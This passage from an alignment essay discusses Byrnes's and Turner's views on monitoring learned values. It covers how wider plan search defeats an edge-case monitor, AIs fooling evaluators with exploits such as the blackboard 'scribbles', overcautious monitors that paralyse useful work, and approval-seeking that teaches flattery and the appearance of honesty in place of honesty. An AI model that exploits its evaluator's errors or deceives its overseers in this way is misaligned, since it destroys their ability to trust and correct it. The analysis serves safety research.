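In the nursing home, the second sign could work well if the kindness assessor gives the drug a high score and the "nobody gets hurt" assessor gives it a low one, since the monitor can detect that disagreement. But the "nobody gets hurt" assessor may have learned from the same videos that smiling people are unharmed, and then both will score the drug highly. We should expect this fairly often, since probes trained in the same way tend to rely on the same cues. The assessors may not be uncertain either. If smiles and kindness always occurred together in the labeled scenes, the kindness assessor can rate a room full of grinning residents as an especially clear example of kindness.

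Even a good monitor loses much of its value when the AI searches widely. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is a cue plan and the monitor catches nine in ten of them, leaving one in 10,000. If the remaining cue plans still score higher than all other plans, an AI that considers 10,000 plans has a 63% chance of choosing one. Without the monitor, it would have the same chance after considering 1,000. The AI therefore has to consider ten times as many plans to reach the same risk, and a faster computer could make up that difference.

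Designers must also decide what the AI should do when the monitor detects an edge case. The simplest option is to make the AI cautious by having the monitor force the plan's score below zero, so that the AI drops the plan. Such an AI may sometimes be unable to decide on anything, but Byrnes doesn't consider this dangerous unless the AI has been put in charge of an emergency, such as a burning airplane. It could still invent useful technology, including safer AI.

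Constant paralysis is a bigger problem. If a project has 100 steps and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each one, the AI will finish without an alarm only 0.6% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, it will do so 37% of the time. Original work would probably trigger many alarms, because it involves situations unlike the training scenes. Byrnes expects programmers to keep reducing the AI's caution until it does something useful, and nobody would then know whether the remaining caution was enough.

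Byrnes would prefer an AI that could ask for information and stay cautious in the meantime. The monitor might stop the AI at each edge case and print its activations, so that people could work out what it was thinking and supply the right score. This is much harder than showing people a disputed image, as concept extrapolation does, because nobody may be able to interpret the AI's thought. He doubts that interpretability tools will be good enough.

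Alternatively, the AI could want to ask its supervisor when it is unsure, as a helpful person does, and use all its intelligence to explain the problem. But this motive is also learned and has its own edge cases, such as when the supervisor is drunk or dead, or when the AI asks a leading question. A separate monitor would offer some protection if the AI's motives were wrong, but this approach relies on those motives. People in AI safety have long disagreed about whether a desire to be helpful would correct its own errors. Byrnes is uncertain but leans toward pessimism.

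### Turner's objection

Everything so far assumes that an AI with a slightly wrong value will seek out the plans where the error is largest. Alex Turner challenged this assumption in 2022. He agreed that an AI whose only aim is a high rating from some evaluator will find plans that fool the evaluator, even when the goal is as simple as making diamonds or petting dogs. He concluded that we shouldn't build such an AI, but he didn't think this showed that values in general have to be perfect.

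He illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version, the boy cares only about how his mother would evaluate his plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans higher if they involve being near the teacher, so the boy starts hanging around the gym. As the boy becomes superintelligent, he looks for stranger errors. He might discover that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. In the other version, the boy cares about working hard. He has no reason to look for the scribbles, because drawing them isn't hard work.

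Turner thinks a real value is a large collection of small influences on decisions. A person who values candy may reach for it when they see it, and may plan to get some when they're hungry. If one of these influences disappeared, the person would still like candy and wouldn't start exploiting its absence. They also have no single number to maximize. An agent that can think about its own thinking will also avoid deceiving itself. An AI that wants diamonds can predict that it won't get any by imagining a brilliant manipulator who convinces it that a worthless plan is full of diamonds.

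Byrnes makes a similar point in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. He says that if a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, he wouldn't alter his own mind to believe that the moon was a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge that idea by his present values, which concern the real moon.

Other researchers replied that the AI decides what counts as fooling itself. A plan that its programmers see as exploiting an error may look to the AI like a clever new idea. This reply seems decisive for shortcuts. An AI that has learned to value smiles won't regard the grinning residents as a trick, because by its own standards the drug really works. The second boy in Turner's story turns out well because the story gives him the right value to begin with, and the question at issue is whether labels can do that for an AI.

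Critics also pointed out that Turner compared unlike things. An AI that pursues ratings may trick the evaluator, and an AI that pursues values may have values other than the intended ones. A powerful search can end badly in either case, so a fair comparison has to consider both. A sophisticated evaluator could also give a low rating to the plan of searching for whatever it rates highest, because such a search tends to find the evaluator's mistakes. On this view, Turner's argument rules out only simple, fixed evaluators, which include frozen value detectors.

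The objection is partly right. People usually consider only a few plans, most of them similar to things they have done before. If the AI in the earlier example considered five random plans for each decision, it would choose a cue plan in about five of every 1,000 decisions. That might be tolerable if the mistakes weren't catastrophic. But one critic noted that it matters how the AI comes up with those few plans. In the labeled-video proposal, the detector supplies the reward, so the first cue plan the AI thinks of would earn an unusually large reward. The AI would then learn to think of similar plans, and the sample of five would no longer be random.

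### Social drives instead of labeled values

Byrnes has become more pessimistic about putting a chosen concept directly into an AI. He now works mostly on a reward function modeled on human social drives, which he thinks could lead to compassion and honesty without anyone labeling those values. The most important drives in his account are Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that other people approve of oneself and unpleasant to think that they disapprove, and it develops into pride and a wish to follow norms. He would probably leave out the corresponding drives that make people pick fights with enemies or enjoy their suffering.

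An AI with only sympathy could repeat the nursing-home drug case on a larger scale. Byrnes imagines a ruthless AI strapping everyone to tables and putting them on heroin drips. He hopes Approval Reward would counteract this by giving the AI a self-image that includes respect for what people want.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* illustrates some of his reasons for preferring social drives with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers him a button that would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever know. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. An AI rewarded only for outward results has no such feeling, and each time it breaks a rule without getting caught, it learns that doing so is rewarded.

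The aliens in this story have no faces and speak by gurgling, so it isn't obvious how a human brain could come to care about them. Byrnes thinks the brainstem contains crude detectors for faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. When these detect a person, they train a second detector, which takes the world-model as input. When they don't, the second detector stops learning but still responds to thoughts. It can therefore respond to the idea of a suffering alien, and the alien's absence doesn't train that response away.

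In 2025 Byrnes thought this pause in learning was an important part of what makes people nice, but he withdrew that claim in 2026. He now writes that pausing by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and that what matters is that the reward depends on the right thing, in this case the belief that the aliens are happy.

So this alternative also relies on a learned detector and simple cues. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses how the AI might fail to recognize people as worth caring about, as humans do when they dehumanize each other, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. But here the cues only have to indicate that a person is present, and a face with a voice is a much better sign of a person than a smile is of kindness in the labeled videos. Conflict cases are also common, since an AI would see plenty of statues and photographs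 and could hear people over the phone. Byrnes would use ordinary machine learning to detect faces and speech. That seems feasible, though somebody would still have to make sure that the AI didn't care about photographs.

Recognizing feelings is harder. One option is to give the AI emotions like ours and let it learn to recognize other people's from its own. Another is to let it watch many videos and then have engineers find and label its concepts of emotions. Byrnes tentatively favors the second, which again relies on labels and requires a choice between updating and freezing them. If the engineers relied on faces, they would also have the problem that people seldom make the standard expression for what they feel.

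Approval Reward creates its own shortcut. Suppose the AI wants Hugh's approval. Hugh may approve of honest, helpful and flattering answers, but he expresses approval each time. Byrnes expects the AI to learn to come across in a way that Hugh likes, which is different from becoming what Hugh would like it to be. Byrnes also thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because how the AI comes across helps predict how somebody will react in the next moment. This is the same problem as undetected lies, with Hugh's reactions in place of the labels.

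He therefore prefers to start from a drive that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. An AI with an innate dislike of confusion would enjoy understanding things and admire others who understand them. Approval Reward might then turn this into pride in being accurate and clear with other people. He believes something like this explains why he is so scrupulous about honesty. His current favorite plan is to build a truth-seeking, disagreeable AI of this kind and have it tell people what it thinks they should do about superintelligence. He says that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that his other ideas seem even worse.

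A dislike of confusion has the advantage that no one has to label examples of honesty to create it. But Byrnes points out that any AI with goals, including a dangerous one, will want to avoid being confused. A liar also needs to know the truth. Whether wanting to understand things leads to wanting to share them honestly depends on how the two drives interact, and Byrnes is still unsure how that works even in people.
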